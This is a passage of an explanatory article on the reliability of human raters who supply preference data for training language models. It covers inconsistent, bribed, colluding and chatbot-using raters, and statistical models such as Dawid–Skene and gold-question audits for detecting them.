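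### Sincere raters who contradict themselves

The dissenter in the example knows what she thinks, but many raters don't, at least on the questions developers ask them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ratings of AI contain many "non-attitudes", answers people give because a form requires one. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later.

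The researchers searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who had scored similar prompts differently. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, and found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The typical PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on about a third of her pairs, so a few bad raters could not have produced the 36% figure.

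One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a rater gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people no reason to have an opinion. They classed 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because such an answer can seem balanced at one time and evasive at another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task,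 and one like a real opinion that was still settling. The researchers chose cases where the scores differed, so the proportions describe the kinds of inconsistency, not how common it is. They also had to infer each rater's state of mind from the content and the scores.

The finding that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped without the least consistent raters also comes from PluriHarms. The paper's abstract presents the accompanying 13-point shift in average ratings as an effect of filtering, but the main text describes it as the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

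The more consistent raters saw more harm, so the inconsistency did not cancel out as random noise would. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, though, because a rater who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing any raters from a small group also reverses some close verdicts, so the fair comparison for the 18.6% is the share that would reverse after removing the same number of raters at random.

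Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the contradictions persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, which suggests that inattention doesn't explain them. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't use these to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

This weakens the repeat test as a detector of laziness. A sincere rater with no settled view on a question might give one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%. She would then repeat herself 58% of the time, exactly like the half-guesser. A company can reduce the problem by repeating items on which most people have firm views, and by comparing a rater with others on the same items. If nearly everyone contradicts themselves on a question, the company should probably rewrite it. The company could also offer a "don't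 know" button, which greatly changes the results of ordinary surveys.

Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters read the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both will pass any repeat test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

### Honest except on one subject

Suppose a bank pays a rater to prefer answers that recommend its mortgages. She judges everything else honestly, and only 5% of her questions concern mortgages. If she matches the consensus 90% of the time on other subjects and 10% of the time on mortgages, her overall score is 86%. The AI company would need about 700 ratings to distinguish that reliably from an honest rater's 90%.

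Sorting her ratings by subject works much faster. An honest rater would go against the consensus on at least four of five mortgage questions only about one time in 2,200, while the bribed rater would do so 92% of the time. If mortgages make up 5% of her work, it takes about 100 ratings to collect five mortgage questions, and a project link could supply that many. But someone must first think to check mortgages. If the company instead checks 1,000 honest raters on 50 subjects each, it should expect about 23 false alarms from the 50,000 checks.

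Someone who sincerely believes that the bank offers the best mortgages would give exactly the same ratings. So would the dissenter from the earlier example, if her 30% of unpopular views all concerned one topic. On that topic she would match the consensus 10% of the time, while a guesser would match it half the time, so a long history can show that she isn't guessing. But no calculation based on her choices alone can show why she disagrees, because a liar and a believer make the same choices.

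The company needs other evidence. It can read her explanations or ask for her reasons. If the subject is factual, it can audit her with questions whose answers are known, since a sincere preference for one bank doesn't explain a wrong answer about its interest rate. It can also ask whether other people with similar experiences agree with her.

That last comparison matters most for questions about offence and harm. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that members of a group that a text insults often disagree with the majority of raters about it and may understand it better. They trained a model to predict each person's rating of how offensive a comment was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Given only the text, the model had an average error of 0.88 points. Adding demographic details and answers to a short survey about the rater's experiences online reduced the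 error to 0.69. The survey alone helped as much as the demographic details alone.

Rater codes did not improve the predictions, but each person had rated only 20 comments, and Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model was poor at using codes. The result is so far weak evidence that developers could anticipate honest dissent without linking anyone's ratings. The method also creates a different privacy problem, because the details it needs can help a reader identify the rater. And even when people like the rater tend to find a comment offensive, she may have called it offensive without reading it.

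### Raters who err together

Shared mistakes reveal a colluding group, even when each member looks normal individually. The group may be friends who share answers in a chat, people paid to vote alike, or one person with several accounts.

If two honest raters each match the consensus 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both go against it on about one question in 100. If one copies the other, that rises to about ten in 100. The chance that two independent raters share ten such errors in 100 questions is less than one in ten million, so this many shared errors is strong evidence of copying, even though 1,000 raters form about half a million pairs. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence, because careful people agree on those anyway.

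Raters aren't fully independent in practice. A trick question can mislead half of them, and people who learned the task from the same confusing manual will misread it in the same way. The company would have to allow for each question's difficulty before accusing anybody. It also needs enough questions that both of the raters it is comparing answered. With session links it can compare two sittings on the same batch, but if the group spreads its work over several weeks, it needs at least project links.

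Collusion is especially dangerous when few people rate each item. If two of the three people rating an answer collude, they form the majority, and the honest rater gets the low agreement score.

Raters may also drift in the same direction without coordinating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful work change which answers people prefer. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a reserved answer and a very comforting one, but strained raters choose the comforting one 60% of the time. If only strained raters do the work, collecting 100,000 ratings instead of 100 would make the 60% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 50%. The reward model would learn to score the comforting answer about 0.4 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. A check based on agreement would not detect this shift, since the raters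 agree with one another.

This is a hypothesis so far. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five testable predictions and a plan for auditing public models. They would look, for example, for a tendency to offer strong emotional validation straight away. That tendency could have many causes, so finding it in a finished model would be weak evidence about the people who rated its answers.

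Annotation companies could test the idea more directly by comparing the same rater's choices at the start and end of a shift. They would only need to record which session each answer came from and when it was given. Testing whether distressing work on one project affects ratings on the next would require a longer record of what each rater saw and when she rested, which is closer to the monitoring that noyb objects to in its complaints.

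*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that someone can also steer a model with honest ratings, by changing only which people judge which items.

### Raters who hand the work to an AI

A rater who pastes each task into a chatbot may look like one of the best on the project, because the chatbot's answers will often match the consensus, may well pass a repeat test, and don't get worse with fatigue. The developer still loses the human judgement it paid for and some of the benefit of asking several people. If three independent raters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time, but this falls to 90% if all three copy the same chatbot and it is right 90% of the time.

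Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that companies had dismissed several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models because they used AI to do their work. The report, for 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. One said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught", but nobody gave an exact number. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

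The documents show how the companies look for AI use. Contractors who review other contractors' work watch for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and tasks finished very quickly. They may not use detection software, which the instructions call unreliable, and they must not use AI themselves, even for translation. The instructions tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". That is sensible, but reviewers need several pieces of work linked to the same person to do it. They must also rely mostly on written explanations, because a bare choice between two answers contains no writing to inspect.

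Academic researchers rely on similar signs. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 mentioned an AI-like style, and as many mentioned unusual speed. About a third had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar, which could also be a sign of collusion. Only nine had been told by the workers themselves that they used AI. Researchers with more than five years of experience had noticed AI use more often, so some of the others may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

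It is less clear how often software completes whole tasks by itself. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific that found little sign of this on most survey platforms. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose work showed that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more careful than most.

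Uncertain signs of AI use lead to false accusations. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers catch 80% of them but also suspect 5% of the honest ones. They would accuse 800 people correctly and 450 wrongly. Checking more of a contractor's work doesn't necessarily help, because someone who naturally writes stiff, formal English will do so every time. Among the researchers who had noticed AI use, 39% had blocked workers for it. Velutharambath and colleagues warn about punishing people on such unreliable signals.

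Reviewers on OpenAI projects are also instructed not to tell contractors why they suspect them, since that would help cheats avoid detection. An honest contractor then can't answer the accusation. In an EU country that has put the Platform Work Directive into law, a company would struggle to keep its reasons secret, because a suspended worker is entitled to them in writing.

### Poor pay and poor instructions

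Whether using AI is bad faith depends on what the rater did with it and what the company had asked for. A rater who has a chatbot translate a difficult paragraph and then makes up her own mind is still trying to judge, even if her contract forbids using a chatbot, but a rater who copies the chatbot's verdict is not. One dismissed contractor told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", which could describe either use.

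Unclear instructions are the better excuse. A rater can't be blamed for failing to judge as asked if nobody explained what she was supposed to judge, or whether a grammar checker counts as AI. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, lists unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training, time pressure and low wages among the problems of American data workers. The union has an interest in making these complaints, but the people it represents are also well placed to know whether they are true. On the OpenAI projects, though, the ban on AI seems to have been clear, since all three of Cox's contractors knew about it.

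Low pay can lead raters to cheat, but it doesn't fully excuse them. If a company pays for ten minutes and a careful judgement takes twenty, a careful rater earns half the advertised hourly rate, while one who pastes the task into a chatbot earns more than the full rate. Over time, the careful raters leave. The company is then partly responsible for the problem, but a rater who submits a chatbot's answer as her own still misleads whoever uses the rating.

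Sabotage is a clearer case. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer to damage the models' training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating, and was probably right. If one rater in 100 always tries to pick the worse answer, an answer that would otherwise win 90% of comparisons still wins 89%. Someone who does this on every subject is also easy to find, because they agree with the consensus far less often than the 50% expected from guessing.

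A developer should discard ratings that a chatbot produced, whatever the reason, since they aren't human judgements. Excluding the rater, or marking her record for future clients, also requires a judgement about her motives. Comparing her with other raters can help. If one person in 50 on a project is using a chatbot, the company should probably talk to that person. If half of them are, it should first look at its instructions and rates of pay.

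## Models that infer each rater's reliability from agreement

A developer can estimate how often each rater is right without knowing the right answers. Raters who are usually right tend to agree with one another, while a rater who guesses on questions with two options agrees with everyone else about half the time. The developer has to know which ratings came from the same person, often only for a short time, but doesn't have to know who that person is.

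### The Dawid–Skene model

Several clinicians may record different findings about the same patient, with no way to check who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates in this situation. Their method was an early *latent-annotator model*, a statistical model that uses the pattern of agreement to estimate the true answers and the raters' reliabilities together.

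The model describes each rater by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often she gives each possible answer for each possible truth. Suppose raters mark chatbot answers as harmful or safe, and 10% of the answers really are harmful:

| | Careful rater marks it "harmful" | Rater who always clicks "safe" marks it "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 80% | 0% |
| Safe answer | 5% | 0% |

The careful rater is right 93.5% of the time and the other rater 90%, so accuracy alone hardly separates them. Their confusion matrices do separate them, because they show that the second rater's clicks don't depend on the correct answer and so provide no information about it.

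*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the model's two main assumptions, that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters make their errors independently. Independence here means that, for a given true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

With the true answers in hand, anyone could fill in the confusion matrices by counting, and with the matrices in hand, anyone could work out the likely answers. The developer has neither. Dawid and Skene used a procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM, which goes back and forth between the two:

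1. Take a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional answers as true, and count how often each rater gave each answer. This fills in the confusion matrices.
3. Use the matrices to work out how probable each possible answer is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, the odds that an answer is harmful start at 1 to 9. If the careful rater marks it harmful, the odds rise sixteenfold, because she marks 80% of harmful answers as harmful but only 5% of safe ones. The probability of harm is then 64%, and a "safe" click from the other rater does not change it. When the procedure returns to step 2, it counts this item as 0.64 of a harmful answer and 0.36 of a safe one.

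Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting point matters.

Step 2 uses the links between ratings by the same rater, because it adds up everything that one rater did. If every rating came from a different person, each sum would have a single term. The procedure would then treat raters who voted with the majority as always right and the rest as always wrong, so it would return the majority vote with far too much confidence.

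Estimating a full confusion matrix for each rater takes many linked ratings. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) gives the number of unknowns per rater as k(k − 1) for k possible answers, which is 2 for a two-way question and 20 for a five-point scale. The median Community Alignment rater made 67 comparisons, or about three for each of those 20 unknowns. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also describe a "one-coin" version with one number per rater, the *reliability* p, which is the probability that she answers correctly.

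Annotation companies have ready access to the method. *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a documentation page from the data-labelling company Toloka, describes the same two alternating steps, with one error matrix for each worker.

### Three raters and no answer key

With two-way questions and one reliability per rater, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, work with the quantity 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong. If two raters make independent errors, then

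2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for their values of 2p − 1. The three rates of agreement give

*ab* = 0.48, *ac* = 0.32, *bc* = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. We can therefore calculate, without knowing any of the correct answers, that *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, which means that Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 70%.

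The developer could not work out Ana's and Ben's reliabilities from their ratings alone, because their 74% agreement fits reliabilities of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%. Adding a third rater solves this only if she does better or worse than guessing. If Carla clicked at random, *ac* and *bc* would both be zero and the division would fail. The developer also has to assume that raters are better than guessing on average, since three people who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as three who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

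*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene model to combine labels from only two AI classifiers. It compensated for the lack of a third by starting the procedure from 400 human-checked labels.

Real agreement rates are also noisy. If the three raters shared 100 questions, the estimate for Ana would typically be off by about eight percentage points, and with 1,000 questions by about two and a half. Weak raters make many more questions necessary. In Bonald and Combes's analysis, the number needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the raters' distance from guessing, so halving that distance takes about sixteen times as many.

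Their method can help protect raters' privacy because it needs only two numbers for each pair of raters: how many questions they shared and on how many they agreed. A company could update these tallies as answers arrive and then discard the record of who chose what. On questions about religion or politics, however, the tallies would still show which raters hold similar views.

Without any links, the developer could still see that two votes on the same question match 67% of the time on average. That rate would fit three raters who are each right about 79% of the time, close to the true average of 80%. But the developer could not learn that Ana is the one to trust.

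### One vote, counted two ways

Suppose three raters with a reliability of 0.55, barely better than guessing, choose answer A, and two raters with a reliability of 0.9 choose answer B. Bonald and Combes prove that, if the reliabilities are known, the best rule is to weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's reliability. Each weak rater's vote then has a weight of 0.2 and each strong rater's vote a weight of 2.2, so one strong vote counts as much as eleven weak ones.

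The three weak votes favour A by odds of (0.55/0.45)³, or about 1.8 to 1. The two strong votes favour B by (0.9/0.1)², or 81 to 1. Together, the five votes favour B by about 44 to 1, so B is right with a probability of about 98%.

Without the links, the developer knows that these raters are right 69% of the time on average but can't tell them apart. Two of the votes for A cancel the two for B, and the remaining vote gives A a 69% probability of being the better choice. Knowing that the five included exactly three weak raters and two strong ones, but not which was which, would raise that probability to only 71%.

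These five raters would split this way on only about 8% of questions. Over all questions, a simple majority vote would be right 84% of the time, the weighted vote 91%, and one of the strong raters alone 90%. Paying the three weak raters would therefore have gained the developer very little accuracy.

### Two crowds with the same average

The value of linking ratings from the same rater depends on how much raters vary in reliability, and unlinked ratings can't reveal that variation. Suppose everyone in one crowd is right 75% of the time, while in another crowd half the people are always right and the other half guess, so they are right half the time. If every rating comes from a new rater, each vote in either crowd has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others. The two crowds then produce the same distribution of votes, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however many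 votes the developer collects.

A majority of five votes is right 90% of the time in either crowd. Linking would not improve on this in the even crowd, because everyone deserves the same weight. In the mixed crowd, a developer who could pick out the perfect raters would be right 98% of the time, and would go wrong only in half the cases where all five raters were guessers.

A standard measure of this difference is *crowd quality*, q, the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters. It is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is always right. The even crowd has a q of 0.25 and the mixed crowd has a q of 0.5.

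Two linked ratings per person are enough to estimate q. On a pair of questions with known answers, someone from the even crowd gets both right 56% of the time, and someone from the mixed crowd does so 62.5% of the time. The crowds also differ without an answer key, since two people who rate the same two questions agree on both 39% of the time in the even crowd and 44% in the mixed crowd.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves the general rule that if each person supplies t observations, the data reveal only the first t moments of the population. The first moment is the average, the second adds the spread, and higher moments give more detail about the shape. With enough people, the error in the estimated distribution of abilities shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which is faster than if each person were scored separately.

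A company could therefore measure the quality of its workforce from pairs of linked answers, while learning almost nothing about any individual. But that measurement doesn't help it judge a particular vote. Even if the company knew for certain that half its raters were perfect, it wouldn't know whether the person who just chose B was one of them.

### Links that last for one batch

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) studies the case between these extremes. They had in mind Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks where workers come and go. Their model uses session linking, with a new label for every batch, so the developer never recognises a rater again after her batch. Each batch has r questions with two possible answers, and each question gets l ratings.

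Before rating begins, the developer assigns questions to batches at random, so that each rater shares questions with many different people. A procedure similar to EM then repeats two steps. It scores each question by adding up the votes, weighted by its current estimate of each rater's reliability, and then raises the weight of raters whose votes fit the scores. When it calculates a rater's weight for a question, it leaves out her answer to that question, so that the answer can't affect its own weight.

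Karger and colleagues proved that reducing the error rate to a target ε requires a number of ratings per question proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε), where q is the crowd's quality, and that their procedure achieves this. Majority voting needs a number proportional to 1/q². When q is 0.1, the factor is 10 for their procedure and 100 for majority voting.

For example, if one rater in ten is perfect and the rest guess, q is 0.1. A developer who knew which raters were perfect would err only on questions that no perfect rater had answered, and would need 22 ratings per question to be right 95% of the time. Majority voting would need about 270, because the votes are right only 55% of the time on average.

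No real procedure reaches the ideal figure of 22, and the proven guarantee is much weaker. Karger and colleagues show that their procedure stays within a constant factor of the ideal, but the constant is so large that they can guarantee 95% accuracy for this crowd only with about 1,180 ratings per question, which is more than majority voting needs. The proof shows how the number of ratings needed grows as raters become less reliable. The evidence that the procedure needs fewer ratings than majority voting at realistic sizes comes from simulations and one small experiment.

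In that experiment, 28 people on Mechanical Turk each answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. The researchers estimated q at about 0.175. They then tested each method on smaller samples of the answers, and their procedure began to beat majority voting at around eight ratings per question.

Their theory had predicted about five. It says that the procedure starts to help once

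(l − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

With five ratings per question, this sets a minimum number of questions per rater. The table also expresses q as a mix of honest raters, who are right 90% of the time, and random clickers.

| Crowd quality q | Share of honest raters, if the rest click at random | Questions per rater needed, with five ratings per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 27 |

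Below the threshold, further rounds of the procedure made the results worse, and the developer did best to stop after one, which amounts to majority voting. Links only begin to help at the threshold, and the Turk workers needed eight ratings instead of five, so a developer should plan for more than the minimum. Even so, a session of six two-way questions, the number of samples in one PrivacyAlign submission, would pass the threshold with only five ratings per question if q were above 0.22, which corresponds to roughly one honest rater in three.

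Batches also don't have to be very long, because extending one beyond about 1/q questions saves only a constant factor. Short-lived pseudonyms can therefore preserve much of the accuracy gained from linking a rater's answers. A laboratory could ask its annotation company to give each rater a new pseudonym every session, so that the laboratory can't link raters across sessions, and still give the better raters more weight within each session.

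With such labels, the developer can't bring a good rater back or keep a bad one away. *Adaptive* assignment, such as buying extra ratings only where the votes are close, may not make up for this. Karger and colleagues proved that it does not change the 1/q rule in the worst case. The developer can choose which question to ask next but not who will answer it, and good raters are scarce.

One exception is when some raters are perfect and the rest guess. The developer can then split 10,000 questions into groups of 100 and give each group to one new person after another until two of them agree on all 100 answers. Two guessers would practically never do so, so the two who agree are almost certainly perfect. But Karger and colleagues warn that this method fails when nobody is perfect, because two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time would agree on all 100 answers only about twice in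 a billion attempts.

In the crowd where one person in ten is perfect, a developer who had found a perfect rater and could keep sending her work would need one rating per question instead of 22. Karger and colleagues conclude that a reliable reputation system is essential to get the full benefit of adaptive assignment, but they don't calculate how large that benefit would be in a real workforce. They also note that nothing stops a worker from starting again with a new account.

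### Colluders and changeable raters

All of these results assume that raters make errors independently, which colluders don't. Suppose five people rate the same questions. Three collude by giving the same random answer to each question, and the other two rate honestly. The colluders always agree with one another, the honest raters agree with each other 82% of the time, and a colluder agrees with an honest rater half the time.

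The colluders also form the majority on every question. If EM starts from the majority vote, it will rate them as perfect and the two honest people as guessers. More data makes this worse, because the false explanation fits the answers about three times better per question than the true one. The Dawid–Skene model has no other way to account for three people who never differ. After ten questions, the false explanation fits about 100,000 times better.

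Random assignment offers some protection without any links. If 20 people in a workforce of 1,000 collude and the company picks five raters at random for each question, three or more of the five will be colluders on about one question in 15,000. If 300 people collude, or one person controls 300 accounts, that rises to about 16% of questions. Sites that let people choose what to rate don't have this protection.

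Raters who change their behaviour violate the assumption that each rater's reliability is constant. The bribed rater from the mortgage example agrees with the consensus so often overall that a model with a single reliability number per rater gives her vote a weight of about 1.8 on everything, including the mortgages on which she cheats. Estimating a separate reliability for each subject avoids this problem but requires more ratings linked to each rater.

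### Hard questions

The Dawid–Skene model also treats all questions of a kind as equally difficult. Suppose that half are easy and half are hard, and that each rater gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, or 75% overall. Because the raters' mistakes are concentrated on the same questions, any two raters agree 70.5% of the time, and the three-rater formula therefore gives a reliability of 82%, which is too high.

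Differences in the difficulty of the questions raters receive distort reliability estimates more. A rater who happens to receive mostly hard questions will look less reliable than an equally good colleague. Random assignment evens this out over a long history but not over a session of six questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a model called GLAD that deals with both problems by estimating how easy each question is. The chance of a correct answer becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)). Someone with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time on a question with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. The extra unknowns require more ratings per question. *HITSnDIFFs* suggests that the Dawid–Skene model suits items of a single type, such as pictures of animals, while models from educational testing suit exams in which every question is different. Ratings of chatbots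 look more like the exam, since a rater may judge a poem and then tax advice.

### Questions without a right answer

It is unclear what the model estimates when raters judge matters of taste or values. Ghafouri and colleagues write that developers who merge preferences assume that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. They argue that these assumptions hold to different degrees for different tasks, and that the field has no tools yet to measure how far they hold for a given rating. Measures of agreement between raters are, in Coyne's words, "clearly out of place" when the raters speak for the public or decide on its behalf.

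These models can do worse than ignore a minority, because they can count its votes as evidence for the opposite view. Suppose that, on a batch of questions about abortion, 70% of raters hold view A, 30% hold the opposite view, B, and everyone reports their own view 90% of the time. The model takes A as the truth. It then estimates a minority rater's reliability at about 0.1 and gives her a weight of −2.2, so her vote for B counts as strong evidence for A.

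Links also let a developer notice the mistake. Raters in the same camp agree with one another 82% of the time and raters in opposite camps 18% of the time, whereas a random clicker agrees with any other rater 50% of the time. A developer who compares pairs of raters will see two coherent groups and can estimate a result for each.

### Preference data for language models

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater, and several researchers have added one. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the gap between two scores by a competence β for each rater:

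P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

When the gap is 2.2, a rater with a β of 1 prefers A 90% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 does so 75% of the time. A rater with a β of 0 clicks at random, and one with a β of −1 prefers A only 10% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses the same idea for values between 0 and 1. It also describes an alternative in which a hidden variable determines whether an annotator is fully committed or labels at random.

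Shejole and colleagues tested their method on questions with correct answers. In the larger dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, making about 250,000 comparisons in total. The plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and also estimating each rater's competence raised this to 79.2%. The gain may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy test questions. On the smaller dataset, about how hard texts are to read, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, while Crowd-BT, an older model of the same kind, reached 70.0%.

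The researchers then added artificial bad raters to the faces data: people who clicked at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or deliberately chose the wrong face. As these grew to 44% of all raters, the models with a term for the rater continued to perform well, while the plain model's performance dropped substantially. So this kind of model is mainly useful as protection against bad raters. A developer with no bad raters gains little from it, but may not know that it has none without first linking some ratings.

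They also simulated what happens when fewer comparisons can be linked to each rater. They kept the total at 25,000 comparisons and increased the number of raters from 500 to 8,000, so the average fell from 50 comparisons per rater to about three. All the methods got worse, though the new one declined less than Crowd-BT.

None of this work involved chatbots, where the right answer is less certain. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies the Dawid–Skene model to judgements of which chatbot answer is more helpful. In the MultiPref dataset, 227 raters could prefer either answer or call it a tie. Their estimated reliabilities averaged 0.65. A few scored below 0.4, but the researchers found this was mainly because they had rated very little, which is a reason not to dismiss anyone over a score from a short session.

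The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, and the researchers left ties out of training. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, a small Llama model trained in the usual way won 43.7% of the time. When training used the reliability estimates and gave extra weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed, it won 46.6%. A Qwen model's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%, although it improved on another benchmark.

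It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the links. The researchers also tried dropping the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about, which requires no rater codes. This brought the Llama model to 45.2% on Arena-Hard, about half of the improvement. On a second benchmark, which corrects for answer length, it produced only about a fifth of the improvement. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding doubtful comparisons, whoever made them. A more direct test would train the same model on MultiPref with the real codes and again with the codes shuffled.

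*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not use rater codes. It gives each comparison a reliability weight and lowers that weight when the reported choice conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Separate weights for every comparison could explain any data, so the method must also assume that most comparisons are reliable.

The method relies on that assumption instead of links. The assumption is reasonable for a large general dataset in which a few people click carelessly. It is much less safe on a narrow topic, where a small group acting in bad faith could supply most of the ratings and the method would then discount the honest comparisons. The method also can't show whether 500 discounted comparisons came from one saboteur or from 500 people who sincerely disagree with the majority.

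## Audits with questions whose answers are known

Comparing raters with one another fails when most of them make the same mistake. The company can also test raters with *gold questions*, whose answers it already knows, by mixing them unmarked among ordinary questions. The three colluders who misled the agreement model by always giving the same random answer would get only about half of the gold questions right. But the audit still requires linking each rater's answers together, because a score counts one rater's correct answers.

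### Making gold questions

Experts have to establish the correct answers first, or software can do it if the subject follows strict rules. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a program that proposes logical statements about a database for crowdworkers to accept or reject. As test questions, the researchers used statements that a reasoning program had derived from the existing definitions, so the correct answer had to be yes. They added others whose correct answer was no so that someone who always clicked yes would fail.

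Definitions rarely settle which of two chatbot answers is better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends questions that have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the task. To find them, the researchers had an existing reward model score pairs of answers and kept the pairs on which it was most confident. In the most confident tenth of pairs, the model agreed with the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets. Experts could then remove any doubtful pairs.

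Questions with known answers that are made this way are deliberately easy. A rater who gets 95% of them right may do much worse on close comparisons, so her score is stronger evidence that she reads the material than that she has good judgment.

In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, the researchers also compared their gold questions with questions that contain an instruction, such as "Please select the first option". They separated raters who got every test question right from those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on ordinary questions when the test used gold questions than when it used instructions. Raters can recognise an instruction at once, so obeying it shows little about how they treat the rest of the work.

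### Mixing, paying for and replacing them

A company can set gold questions as an entrance quiz, scatter them through the work, or do both. In the database project, each set of questions included one test question, and a worker who missed it lost the pay for the whole set. The researchers cite a recommendation that test questions make up 10–20% of the total. At 10%, a laboratory pays for 100 ratings and gets 90 new ones, so each new rating costs 11% more. At 20%, it costs 25% more. On a $500,000 contract, the laboratory would spend between $50,000 and $100,000 on test questions.

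An entrance quiz costs less because each rater takes it only once, but Karger and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee effort afterwards. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends that a quiz cover the different types of question in the task and be too hard to pass without understanding the instructions. A company can also use gold questions to train raters by telling them the right answers, but it then can't test the same people with those questions again.

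Raters can learn to recognise reused gold questions, so a company has to keep replacing them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions an alternative in which experts check selected answers after raters submit them. This avoids repeating test questions, but the company learns the scores later and pays an expert for each check.

### How many are enough

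An early answer came from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied numerical estimates, such as prices. One rater may consistently guess too high and another too low, and gold questions let the developer measure each person's bias and subtract it. If each rater answers ℓ questions, of which k are gold, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

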